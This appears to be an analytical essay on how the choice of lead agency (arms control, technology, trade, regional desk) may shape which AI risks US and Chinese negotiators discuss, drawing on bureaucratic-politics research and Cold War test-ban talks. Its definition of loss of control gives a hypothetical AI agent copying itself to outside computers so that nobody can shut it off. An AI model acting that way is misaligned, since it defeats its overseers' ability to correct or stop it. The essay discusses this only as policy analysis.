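# How the choice of lead negotiating agency affects which AI risks governments discuss

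## Who speaks for a government in talks about AI

Governments have begun to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) with one another, and each has to decide which officials will represent it. Arms-control diplomats, technology officials, trade and finance officials, and the diplomats who manage relations with a particular country each have a reasonable claim to the job, and none is the obvious choice.

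The United States and China have tried two arrangements for their talks about AI. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese summary, Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, met two American technology and security officials in Geneva in May 2024. They were Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. In New York in September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade with Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

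An official's institutional home is the ministry, agency or bureau that employs the official and determines their mandate, career and contacts. The institutional homes of the officials on both sides changed between the Geneva and New York talks. This change might affect which dangers governments discuss and how seriously. It might also have little effect, if leaders, events and national interests set the agenda and the choice of agency follows from it.

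### How a delegation is made

The process usually starts above the agency level. The White House traced the Geneva talks to a November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that government experts should meet about the risks of advanced AI. The leaders had chosen the broad subject before the experts met, which gives some support to the view that agencies follow an agenda set by leaders.

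The lead agency is the body that heads a delegation, drafts its instructions and proposes its agenda. The US State Department publishes its internal rules, so outsiders can follow the American procedure. Under its *Action and Clearance Procedures*, each matter goes to a single "action office", which writes the draft, determines which other offices must approve it, and makes the first judgement about how high up the decision should be made. The approving offices cannot add further approvers without the action office's agreement. Any office assigned a matter gets these considerable powers, whatever its rank.

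The other offices review the draft through clearance. An office with a "substantial interest" may concur or dissent, and a dissent that nobody can reconcile goes to an official senior to both sides. An office with only a "collateral interest" gives advice. The action office must consult it and report any objection, but does not need its approval. If a trade office drafts instructions for talks on AI and decides that the people who test AI models have only a collateral interest, the testers can comment on the draft, but it can go ahead without their approval.

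When other agencies can also approve, amend or block a delegation's instructions, the process is called interagency clearance. For treaties and other significant agreements, the State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* sets out the Circular 175 procedure, which dates back to a 1955 departmental circular. Nobody may open negotiations, or even exploratory discussions, without written authority from the secretary of state or an official the secretary has empowered to grant it. The request must clear the department's lawyers, its legislative office, the appropriate bureaus and any other agency with primary responsibility or a substantial interest. Authority to negotiate does not include authority to sign, and negotiators may not present positions beyond their instructions. The procedure also covers agreements that another agency concludes in its own name, so moving AI talks to the Treasury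 would not by itself exempt them.

A dialogue that is not meant to produce an agreement may well fall outside these requirements, and the requirements for a non-binding text are lighter. Under a 2023 rule in the Federal Register, the agency that negotiated such a text is the first to judge whether it is significant enough to report to Congress. The lead agency therefore has some discretion at the end of the process as well as at the beginning.

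Official guidance from the Commerce Department says that a delegate represents the United States as a whole, never an agency, and that all interested agencies have a chance to contribute to or clear the position papers. Officials may not follow this norm, but it is a serious objection to the view that the lead agency matters. If every interested agency has already approved the instructions, it should make little difference who delivers them. Delegations also include officials from several agencies. In Geneva, the Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Yang Tao brought officials from China's ministries for science and industry, its state planning commission and its internet regulator.

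The last step is the readout, a government's own published summary of a closed meeting. Readouts are the main public evidence about most talks, but they are poor evidence because they show what a government wanted others to know. After the Geneva talks, the White House wrote that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese readout, which Yang Tao's department published on its own blog, omitted that complaint and reported a protest against American restrictions. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the summaries of the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026 and finds that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. A topic's absence from a readout is therefore only weak evidence that nobody raised it.

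### Four kinds of institutional home

Four kinds of agency commonly lead a government's AI diplomacy. They differ in their mandates, the foreigners they usually deal with, what they usually produce and what they count as success. Official descriptions cover the mandates fairly well, but the standards of success are largely inferred from the agencies' work.

Arms-control offices exist to limit dangerous capabilities. The relevant department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists disarmament, non-proliferation and export control among its subjects, organises treaty negotiations and works on compliance. It usually deals with other countries' arms controllers, many of whom have met for years in the same United Nations committees. They usually seek a treaty or a smaller confidence-building measure, such as a duty to notify. They succeed when both sides accept a restriction that each can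 check. This approach may have limited use for AI. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the US-China talks of 2026, an arms-control framework may prove unworkable for agreements on testing and releasing models, because so many commercial interests are at stake.

Technology offices deal mostly with companies, standards bodies and one another. The clearest American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it test theirs, and it has no power to stop a release. Such offices produce test results, standards and technical guidance, and they probably judge success by whether others can repeat their measurements. But "technology official" is a loose category. Chhabra also held a technology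 post, but he might want quite different meetings from a CAISI engineer because he was on the national-security staff, where the natural concern is what a rival could do with a model.

Trade and finance ministries handle tariffs, investment, sanctions and market access, and they negotiate package deals with other economic ministers. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, the New York round covered AI alongside reciprocal tariff cuts, planned councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier arrangement made in Kuala Lumpur. For these ministries, a successful negotiation produces a concession that a minister can announce. Unlike other agencies that might lead AI talks, they usually have the authority to concede on one subject in return for a gain on another. They also tend to see AI as an asset. In a speech reported in Fox Business' *Bessent lays out 5 principles guiding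 Trump admin's approach to economic statecraft*, Bessent described AI as a source of national power in which the United States must lead. Yet the dialogue he went on to promote was meant to share methods for testing models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so a negotiator's job title is not enough to predict the agenda.

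A regional desk, such as Yang Tao's department, is the part of a foreign ministry that manages relations with one country or region, whatever the subject. It deals with the other country's embassy and the corresponding desk in that country's foreign ministry, and it produces visits, summit preparations, joint statements and formal protests. It succeeds when the relationship stays steady and the other side has heard its complaints. The Chinese readout from Geneva, which included a protest and reaffirmed what the two leaders had agreed, fits this description well. This is only limited evidence that the choice of lead agency shaped the readout, because the American readout also stressed open lines of communication and the responsible management of competition, and technology and security officials had led that delegation.

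Agencies with the same label can do different work in different countries. Sun Xiaobo heads the Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department. The ministry's website also lists Sun as its Coordinator for AI Affairs, and Sun spoke in that role at a meeting on AI and human development in August 2026. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) describes a Chinese white paper on arms control that covers outer space, cyberspace, AI and the governance of technology generally. The US State Department's arms-control bureau has a narrower field of deterrence, escalation and strategic stability. An American who asked to meet China's arms-control officials about AI could therefore end up discussing economic development. The two countries' commerce agencies differ even more. The US Commerce Department contains the government's main testers of AI models, while China's commerce ministry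 works on AI chiefly through trade tools and export controls, so officials from the two may have almost no expertise in common.

### Misuse, loss of control and evaluation

Three subjects matter most when comparing agendas. One is misuse, which is harm that a person or state deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a criminal might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and then lock the hospital's records for ransom.

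Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a company that intends no harm might tell an AI agent to keep a service running no matter what. The agent might then copy itself to outside computers so that nobody can switch it off, and the engineers might be unable to find all the copies.

An evaluation is a structured test, run before or after release, of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Since April 2024, for example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to learn whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

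Evaluation is a method for finding risks, not a risk itself, even when a communiqué lists testing alongside misuse and loss of control. The nuclear tests look for misuse. Other tests look for signs that a model would resist correction, and a government can fund many tests of one kind and none of the other. A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified testing of advanced models, mainly for their ability to discover and exploit software flaws. The Asia Society warned that a process designed for cyber defence might not capture the full range of concerns, including autonomous behaviour and the control of models. If officials at a future meeting spend a week comparing such tests, they will be discussing evaluation much more, but they may not be discussing loss of control any more than before.

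Both governments have terms for these dangers, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain why a delegation leaves one out. For example, the version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

### Three levels of attention

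A three-level scale measures governments' attention to a risk better than a count of mentions, because official texts mention many things that officials then do nothing about. At the lowest level, a text names the risk. At the second, officials spend time on it by meeting, exchanging papers or running an exercise. At the highest, governments commit to doing something about it or to refraining from something.

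Consider an invented communiqué:

> The two governments discussed the benefits and risks of AI, including the possibility that advanced systems escape human control. Their experts spent a day comparing tests of whether a model can help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. Each government will warn the other within 24 hours if it learns that criminals are using AI to attack the other's power grid.

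Loss of control reaches only the lowest level, since the text names it but gives it no working time or commitment. Misuse gets working time in the second sentence and a commitment in the third. Evaluation also gets working time, but the tests concern a virus that someone would make on purpose, so the day counts towards misuse as well. Almost all of the text's substance therefore concerns misuse, although a minister could fairly present it as an agreement on AI safety.

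Real texts are harder to place. The closing line of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), on the New York meeting, mentions AI but no particular risk, so it falls below the lowest level. A promise of future talks is a promise of working time, which counts only once the officials have met. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing also agreed to create an incident channel, a line by which one government alerts the other to a serious event involving AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The channel is a commitment of some sort, but until the two sides define an incident, nobody can say whether it concerns misuse, loss of control or both.

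The levels are a rough ordering and don't measure quality. A month of hard technical work can be worth more than a vague pledge. Working time is also the hardest level for outsiders to observe, because the work happens in private and readouts reduce it to a phrase.

### The question

Judging whether the choice of lead agency changed a meeting's agenda requires comparing that meeting with a hypothetical one in the same year, between the same two states and about the same models, with only the lead agency changed.

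The Geneva and New York talks do not allow that comparison because, between them, the United States changed presidents, the models became far more capable and both governments replaced their negotiators. Any of these changes could explain any difference in the agendas. A president who mainly wants a trade deal will also send a trade negotiator, so both the choice of negotiator and the agenda result from what the president wanted.

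How a government chose its lead agency is therefore part of the evidence. The Asia Society credited Bessent's role partly to his long-standing interest in AI and partly to the trade negotiations the president had already assigned him, which led to the AI dialogue. To the extent that the Treasury was given AI because it was already running the trade talks, its effect on the agenda is easier to separate from the president's views about AI. Better evidence would come from a government that moved a subject from one office to another while its rivals, its leaders and the technology stayed much the same. Whether the agenda changed after the move would then indicate, though not prove, whether the office mattered.

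## The argument that an official's department shapes the agenda

The claim that the lead agency affects which AI risks governments discuss depends on four premises. First, officials in different departments must know and notice different things. Second, the lead agency must have real power over the agenda. Third, other agencies and the other government must leave it some of that power. Fourth, the agenda must affect what the governments agree to, or the choice of agency would change only the conversation. If any premise is false, the claim fails, and if several are only partly true, the effect could be real but too small to matter. The evidence comes mostly from military planning, Cold War crises and climate finance negotiations, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

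### What officials know and notice

Graham Allison, an American political scientist, gave the argument its best-known form in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Analysts had usually treated a government as a single rational decision-maker, and Allison added two other models. In the organisational model, large organisations divide a problem into parts and handle each with existing routines. In the governmental politics model, policy results from bargaining between officials whose posts give them different priorities. The governmental politics model is close to Miles's law, the saying that "where you stand depends on where you sit". It is named after Rufus Miles, a US budget official who in the 1940s saw a colleague criticise an agency, then take a job there and begin to defend it.

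The two models differ on why a trade official might not raise loss of control. Under the organisational model, nothing in the official's training or daily work brings it to mind. Under the bargaining model, the official may understand the danger but avoid raising it because a safety agreement would give influence to another department. The organisational model probably matters more here, because an agenda depends first on which subjects people think to bring up.

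Nuclear war planning is a clear case of an organisational blind spot. Eden (2003), in *Whole World on Fire*, asked why American planners spent more than half a century predicting the damage from a nuclear weapon's blast but not from the fires it would start. A firestorm would reach two to five times as far as the blast damage, according to *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, a summary from CISAC, Eden's research centre at Stanford University. Because area grows with the square of distance, fire could destroy four to twenty-five times as much ground.

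Eden traces the gap to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing, which led to very good predictions of blast but did not improve knowledge about fire. Expert communities outside the military reinforced the imbalance. Cunningham (2005), reviewing *Whole World on Fire*, repeats the physicist Theodore Postol's complaint about the weapons tests of the early 1950s, that everything had burned down and the investigators were worrying about a nail. People kept improving what they already did well, so fire was neglected without anyone having to decide to ignore it. By CISAC's account, the government underestimated its own weapons and built far more warheads than its war plans needed. Frank Smith has made a related argument about American defences against biological weapons.

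Physics Today's review of *Whole World on Fire* was hostile. The reviewer, who had first studied the subject formally in 1980, thought Eden had mistaken a fact long familiar to specialists for a discovery and then assumed a conspiracy to hide it. The conspiracy charge is hard to reconcile with Eden's explanation, which relies on routine. The other complaint is more useful, because if specialists did know about fire, the planners' problem was less ignorance than a failure to use available knowledge in their plans. A delegation could fail in the same way even with an expert on loss of control working in the same building.

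One case of failure can't show how common such failures are. Robert Schub, a political scientist at Rutgers, measured the differences between departments more systematically in *Informing the Leader* (2022). Schub identified 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration, when an American president and advisers considered using force. Schub then collected advisers' memos to the president and transcripts of meetings the president attended, which together contain 5,404 statements by 176 speakers.

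Schub sorted a sample of 475 texts by hand, by whether they dealt with an adversary's military attributes, such as where its forces were, or its political ones, such as its unity at home and resolve. An algorithm learned which words distinguished the two kinds and classified 88% of texts correctly in checks against the hand-sorted sample. It then scored everything each department had told the president in each crisis, from 0 for the most military content to 1 for the most political.

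The average score was 0.55, and State Department officials scored at least 0.09 higher than officials elsewhere. The gap could be much wider in a single crisis. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, the State Department scored 0.89, while the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff averaged 0.35. Defence officials compared airstrikes with mining harbours, while the diplomats discussed how Moscow and Pyongyang would react. A cruder measure, which labelled each department's advice as either political or military, gave a weaker result. When Schub compared departments within the same crisis, the difference between the State Department and all other agencies was no longer statistically significant, although the difference from the military departments remained large.

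Schub also compared the advisers' recommendations and found that in nearly half of the crises, civilian officials from the State and Defense Departments took substantively the same positions. Defence officials were more aggressive in 30% of crises and diplomats in 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Miles's law therefore predicted officials' positions poorly. Their departments did predict well what they talked about, which is all that the claim about agendas requires.

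One reason for caution is that Schub's speakers were advising a president about war, often in a hurry, whereas AI negotiators have more time and mostly meet foreign officials out of their leader's sight. Schub suspects that officials further from the leader may be more parochial, which would strengthen the effect, but the study did not test this at scale. Another reason is that leaders ask advisers about their specialties and discourage them from going beyond these. President Obama reportedly criticised Secretary of State John Kerry for bringing military plans on Syria. So some of the difference between departments may come from what leaders ask for, as the rival explanation would predict.

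Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, found no departmental bias in the US Navy, where it ought to be easiest to find. Aviators, submariners and surface officers compete for the navy's money, and the chief of naval operations, the service's top officer, comes from one of these branches and has great influence over the fleet. Rhodes found that the chief's branch did not predict the share of the procurement budget that went to aircraft (fiscal years 1956 to 1988), the types of ship the navy built (1953 to 1988) or the changing mix of the fleet (1950 to 1986). For example, aircraft took an average of 34.5% of the procurement budget under Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who became chief in 1970 and said he had corrected his predecessors' excessive emphasis on aviation. The average under the three previous chiefs was 35.5%, and Rhodes could not distinguish the difference from zero.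 Shared ideas about how navies fight predicted the makeup of the fleet better than the chiefs' interests did.

Aggregate budgets may hide some of the politics. Lebovic (1994), in *Riding Waves or Making Waves?*, divided American defence spending between 1981 and 1993 by service and type of weapon, and found that budgets grew as programmes diversified. But this does not overturn Rhodes's result, which remains a serious problem for the claim that an official's background affects policy. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that officials from different backgrounds raise different subjects, since a submariner could talk about submarines at every meeting without changing the fleet.

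Departments can also learn. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out that modern agencies employ people from several professions. When environmental analysts joined the US Army Corps of Engineers, the questions they raised about water projects were routine in their own field but unfamiliar to the engineers. A commerce ministry that employs people to test AI models, as the American one does, may therefore notice risks not usually associated with commerce. Concern alone is probably not enough, however. In a survey by the Coalition of Finance Ministers for Climate Action (2025), most finance ministries were worried about the physical effects of climate change but found it difficult to build those effects into their economic analyses.

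### Power over what comes up

Political scientists usually trace the study of agenda control to *Two Faces of Power* (1962), in which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power both by winning open disputes and by keeping disputes from arising. In one of their examples, a professor resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but stays silent when the time comes. An observer who counted only votes and arguments would conclude that the policy had no opponents.

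A lead agency can exert this sort of control because it writes the first draft and, under the State Department's rules, picks the offices that must approve it. Skovgaard (2017) notes in *Limiting costs or correcting market failures?* that the lead also chairs the government's internal meetings. An agency that wanted to keep loss of control of AI out of a meeting could write a draft about cyberattacks, and would have to defend the omission only if someone objected.

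Allison described something similar in the Cuban missile crisis. In a passage that Bendor and Hammond quote, he wrote that an organisation may control a choice by "serving up one real alternative framed by two extremes". The US Air Force came close to doing this with a possible airstrike on Cuba, though apparently more by habit than by design. It already had a plan for bombing Cuba as part of an invasion, so its officers talked about some 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known missile sites. They had also classified the Soviet missiles as mobile, and their commander would not guarantee that a small strike would destroy them all. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade while the small strike looked unworkable. The following week, civilian experts established that the missiles were not mobile.

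Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, interprets the same events differently. Kennedy had other reasons to prefer a blockade, which left an airstrike available for later and avoided comparisons with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Kennedy also personally ruled out both doing nothing and relying on diplomatic protest, which Krasner considers the most important decision of the crisis. On this reading, the president decided what kinds of options were considered, while the Air Force influenced one option.

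Agenda control is also hard to prove. A subject may be missing from a meeting because someone suppressed it or because nobody wanted to discuss it. Successful suppression leaves little trace, so a researcher who expects hidden power can always find it. The absence of loss of control from an agenda would be weak evidence of agenda control by itself, but good evidence if an earlier draft had listed it and the lead agency's later version omitted it.

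### Leaders, other agencies and the other side

Krasner's general objection is that presidents create much of the bureaucracy that supposedly constrains them. A president picks department heads, who tend to share the president's views and can lose their jobs if they stop. The president also decides who gets a hearing, and can move tasks between agencies or set up new agencies. Officials also often ignore their departments' supposed interests. In discussions of Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defence argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives.

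Bendor and Hammond question Allison's bargaining model by asking why a president would bargain with people whom the president appointed and can command or dismiss. They find that subordinates have leverage in two circumstances. Some have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, who can make a decision politically damaging for the president. Others know more than the president, so they can influence which problems and advice reach the president and how officials carry out decisions. This second advantage works best when the president doesn't realise that anything is missing. Open bargaining would alert the president, so it is a poor way to use this advantage.

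Under both critiques, departments can still matter when leaders are not paying attention. Krasner accepts that some options never reach the president and that agencies may then follow their own objectives. Bendor and Hammond cite an earlier test of several models in which bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and senior aides ignored an issue or had no clear preference about it. Leaders can neglect even large questions. Rhodes reviewed papers in Lyndon Johnson's presidential library and found no evidence that Johnson had ever considered what the navy as a whole should look like, even though much of the fleet was becoming obsolete.

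Talks about AI probably have both kinds of question. Biden and Xi had already set the subject of the Geneva meeting when they met at Woodside, and no agency could easily have changed it. But how long a delegation spends on loss of control seems like a detail that leaders leave to officials. If so, the lead agency would have more influence over how time is divided within a subject than over the subject itself.

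Close attention from a leader does not guarantee obedience either. During the missile crisis, Kennedy ordered the navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500 to give the Soviet leader more time, but Allison's evidence suggests that the navy did not do so promptly. Krasner rejects most of Allison's account of how Kennedy made decisions, but finds his account of how officials carried them out more convincing. A negotiator ordered to raise the risk of losing control of AI can comply by reading out a paragraph about it, without pursuing the discussion further.

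Other agencies could restore the balance during clearance if they have some influence. A government might also try to keep a neglected risk on the agenda by creating a small office devoted to it. Drezner, in *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*, suggests that agencies with a strong mission are more likely to survive if they are insulated from the rest of the bureaucracy, but that insulation makes them unlikely to influence the broad lines of policy. An insulated AI safety office could therefore last for decades without affecting any negotiating instructions.

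The foreign government is a more serious check, because both sides must accept an agenda. If Washington sends a trade official who has no interest in loss of control, Beijing can still propose it, and the American will need a reason to refuse. This depends on whom Beijing sends and on whether each government understands what the other wants. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost 2025) uses sources from six countries to study India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, and concludes that the sending government's own institutions can degrade a message before the other side receives it. The receiving government may then not propose a subject because it never learned that anyone on the other side would welcome it.

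### From the agenda to the agreement

Even a lead agency with full control of the agenda might not affect the result, because governments may sign only what their interests already favour. The closest thing to a direct comparison of ministries on one subject comes from climate finance, the money richer countries provide to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to climate change.

Jakob Skovgaard, a political scientist at Lund University, has studied what happens when finance ministries take part in these negotiations. A ministry can see the money as spending to limit, which Skovgaard calls the budget frame, or as a way to correct a market failure, since polluters do not pay for the damage they cause. The budget frame leads rich countries to resist targets for their own contributions, and emerging economies to demand as much as possible from rich countries while promising nothing themselves.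 The market failure frame makes both more willing to contribute if others do.

Skovgaard compared Denmark, India, Indonesia and the United States, using official documents and interviews with 14 people, most of them senior officials. The results suggested that a finance ministry takes a less cooperative position when it has the lead. Skovgaard had expected the opposite, because a lead ministry would have to chair meetings with other ministries and face foreign negotiators in person.

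| Country | Did the finance ministry lead? | Its main view of climate finance | Other ministries involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | No | Correcting a market failure | Disagreed at times and wanted to give more |
| India | Yes, from 2011 | Budget frame | Shared the finance ministry's emphasis |
| Indonesia | No | Correcting a market failure | Generally agreed |
| United States | Yes, from 2008–09 | Mixed, with positions closer to the budget frame | Generally agreed |

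The last column makes this weaker evidence that the lead matters than it first appears. In India and the United States, where finance ministries led, the other departments held much the same position, so a different lead might have produced the same policy. American officials in every department faced a Congress hostile to climate spending. Denmark is the only one of the four where ministries clearly disagreed, and there the finance ministry did not lead. If it had, Denmark might have offered less money and put less trust in the UN's climate institutions, but nobody can check that. Four countries are also a small sample, and Skovgaard left open whether the frames influenced the ministries' positions or the countries' negotiating positions.

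The comparison also weakens any simple reading of Miles's law. All four ministries had similar responsibilities, and the American and Indian officials had the same sort of training in economics as the Danes and Indonesians, yet they saw the subject differently.

A transfer of responsibility within the European Union is closer to the comparison this question requires. *Greener than expected?* (Skovgaard 2015) examines what happened after climate finance moved in spring 2009 from the council of the member states' environment ministers to the council of their finance ministers. Concerns about responding effectively to climate change and limiting public spending both quickly took hold among the finance ministers and substantially influenced decisions. The ministers reached a consensus on most issues, but in October 2009 they could not agree on a joint position because some governments insisted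 on limiting expenditure, and only the heads of government could resolve the dispute.

The European case supports both explanations. The finance ministers' concerns affected the decisions, as we would expect if the lead agency shapes the agenda, and leaders then settled the question that was too important to leave to ministers. The transfer also lasted, since finance ministers were still adopting the EU's conclusions on climate finance in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European finance ministers want to study "innovative options"*.

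*The G20 and Climate Finance* compares the communiqué that G20 finance ministers issued in 2009 with the UN negotiating text of the period. The ministers recognised different sources of money, including private investment and carbon markets, while the UN text contained a wide range of figures in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not agreed. The contrast suggests that the type of official may matter, but the two forums also had different members and different jobs.

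Some evidence comes from money that governments actually spent. In a study of seven donor countries, Pickering, Skovgaard and colleagues (2013) found that environment and finance ministries often played contrasting roles in dividing funds between regions and between cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. Peterson and Skovgaard, in *Bureaucratic politics and the allocation of climate finance*, found that donors were more likely to fund their allies in the UN climate talks when the environment ministry took part in the decision. When that ministry led, non-allies tended to receive less than allies. The development ministry's involvement made poorer countries more likely to be chosen as recipients but did not bring them more money.

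These are effects on real outcomes, and the distinction between taking part and leading is the one that matters for delegations. However, a lead agency probably affects an international agreement less than an aid budget, because a government can decide by itself where to send its aid but not what another government will promise.

### An invented ten-hour meeting

A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured their real equivalents. Suppose that two agencies in one government divide a ten-hour meeting on AI between topics, and that the salience of a topic is the share of the meeting that an agency would give it if the agency decided alone. The lead agency's preferences count for 0.7 of the final decision and the other agency's for 0.3. The time for any topic is then:

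hours = 10 × (0.7 × lead agency's salience + 0.3 × other agency's salience)

An arms-control office gives loss of control a salience of 0.20, and a trade office gives it 0.05. If the arms-control office leads, the topic gets 10 × (0.14 + 0.015), or 1.55 hours. It gets 36 minutes less if the trade office leads, for a total of 10 × (0.035 + 0.06), or 0.95 hours.

Changing any one of the premises can shrink the 36-minute difference. If the trade office hires model testers and the salience of loss of control there rises to 0.20, both arrangements give the topic two hours and the difference disappears. If clearance gives the two agencies equal weight, both arrangements give it 1.25 hours. If a foreign government controls half of the meeting and does not care whom the other side sends, the difference falls to 18 minutes. If the leader orders the delegation to reserve two hours for loss of control,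 the topic gets two hours under either office.

The leader's order would give both departments the same amount of time, but they might still use it to discuss different things. Arms controllers might spend their two hours on a duty to notify the other side of an accident, while trade officials might spend theirs on how a common safety standard would affect exports. The calculation also does not estimate whether more discussion would lead to an agreement. An extra 36 minutes could be decisive if the two sides were close to a commitment and worthless if they were not, and the climate evidence does not show how many commitments a given amount of discussion produces.

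### Why leaders' choices confuse the evidence

A leader's existing goals can determine both the agency and the agenda, as when a president who wants a trade deal sends a trade negotiator. According to *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025), leaders rely on advisers for information but also design the process that limits the advisers' influence. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost, 2025) includes the criteria leaders use to select officials in its review of how bureaucracies affect foreign policy.

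The invented meeting shows how misleading this could be. Suppose one leader fears loss of control, chooses the arms-control office and reserves two hours for the topic. A second leader has no such fear, chooses the trade office and gives no order, so the topic gets 0.95 hours. An observer who attributed the whole 1.05-hour gap to the choice of office would be wrong. The first leader's order would have produced two hours under the trade office too, so for that leader the office accounts for none of the gap. For the second leader, it accounts for somewhat more than half, because choosing the arms-control office would have added 0.6 hours.

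Zumwalt's appointment to run the US Navy is a real example of selection. According to accounts that Rhodes cites, the civilian secretaries wanted new ideas and a different perspective, and Zumwalt's background in surface ships was part of his appeal. Zumwalt reported that not being an aviator was one of the criteria. Spending on aircraft did not fall significantly after the appointment, so even appointing an official partly for his background had no visible effect on that part of the budget. If spending had fallen, the change might have reflected the secretaries' wishes as much as Zumwalt's.

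A transfer between offices is better evidence when its cause has nothing to do with AI. For example, a minister might resign over a scandal, a legislature might abolish a department, or a government might merge two ministries to save money. If the rival explanation is right, the agenda should not change after such a transfer. It should change when a new leader takes over or a serious incident occurs, even if the same agency keeps leading the talks. Researchers should look for both patterns, because both explanations could be partly right.

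The order of events can also help. If a leader demanded action on loss of control before choosing an agency, the demand probably led to the choice. If officials had already put the topic in their own drafts and the leader took it up later, the officials probably influenced the leader. Comparing the lead agency's first draft of an agenda, the version that survived clearance, and what the delegates actually discussed would be especially informative, because it would show who added or removed topics at each step. Governments rarely release such papers quickly. Schub's archive ends with the Carter administration, partly because the necessary records ended there, so a similar study of today's AI talks may have to wait decades.

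## Technical experts and political delegates: nuclear talks

Governments have opened many of their records of Cold War nuclear talks, so researchers can compare who the delegates were, what instructions they had and what they agreed to. Researchers can also use the records to separate expertise, authority and departmental interest, which people often treat as one. Expertise is what an official can judge without help, and authority is what the official can promise on the government's behalf. Departmental interest is what the official's employer stands to gain or lose. A weapons scientist may have great expertise, no authority, and an employer that would lose work if the talks succeeded.

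A counterpart mismatch occurs when the two sides in a meeting send officials with different kinds of expertise or authority. At the 2024 Geneva meeting on AI, for example, the head of a regional department faced technology and security officials. Opposed interests alone don't create a mismatch, since two physicists from rival laboratories may disagree and still understand each other's questions. When there is a mismatch, one delegation may be unable to answer the other's questions, or may present a technical finding that the other treats as a commitment.

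### The Conference of Experts

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same, just before the United States was due to begin a large series of tests. President Eisenhower responded with a letter proposing that experts study how to detect violations of a ban. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), the State Department drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. Nobody had worked out what to do if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted, which he did in May. A technical meeting was attractive partly because both supporters and opponents of a ban within the administration could agree to it.

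The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States appointed three scientists and no diplomats. The chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had a reputation for neutrality on a test ban. Robert Bacher was somewhat in favour, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran a weapons laboratory, was against. Officials wanted this balance because they expected the scientists' opinions to affect their technical judgements. The State Department supplied only junior advisers, including the 33-year-old in charge of its disarmament work.

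The Soviet panel also consisted mostly of scientists, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, but it included Semyon Tsarapkin, one of the country's leading diplomats. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but participants could plainly see that he was crucial in setting the Eastern position. The Soviet side therefore had more authority than the Western side, though the two had comparable expertise.

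John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told reporters that the experts would treat their task as purely scientific and need no political guidance. But no practical system could catch every test, so someone had to decide how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate. The answer depended on both the instruments and what a rival could learn from small secret tests. The administration never chose a figure and left the matter to its delegation.

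The need to detect underground tests largely determined the size of the network. Instruments could detect these tests only by seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion first pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake usually pulls some of it inward. The Western scientists wanted five stations to record this first movement clearly. The delegates considered three network designs, and how well each performed depended on the explosion's yield in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

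| Design | Control posts | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | Would identify 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons (a Western estimate) |
| First Western design | About 650 | Would identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed design | 160–170 on land and about 10 ships | Would recognise about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton one |

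Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* gives the agreed specifications. Sixty of the land posts would be on islands. Posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and up to 1,700 kilometres apart in quieter parts of the continents, and each might need about 30 specialists. They would monitor seismic waves, sound waves and radio signals, and collect radioactive debris. The network would still fail to identify between 20 and 100 events a year that were at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. International teams could visit the sites of these events.

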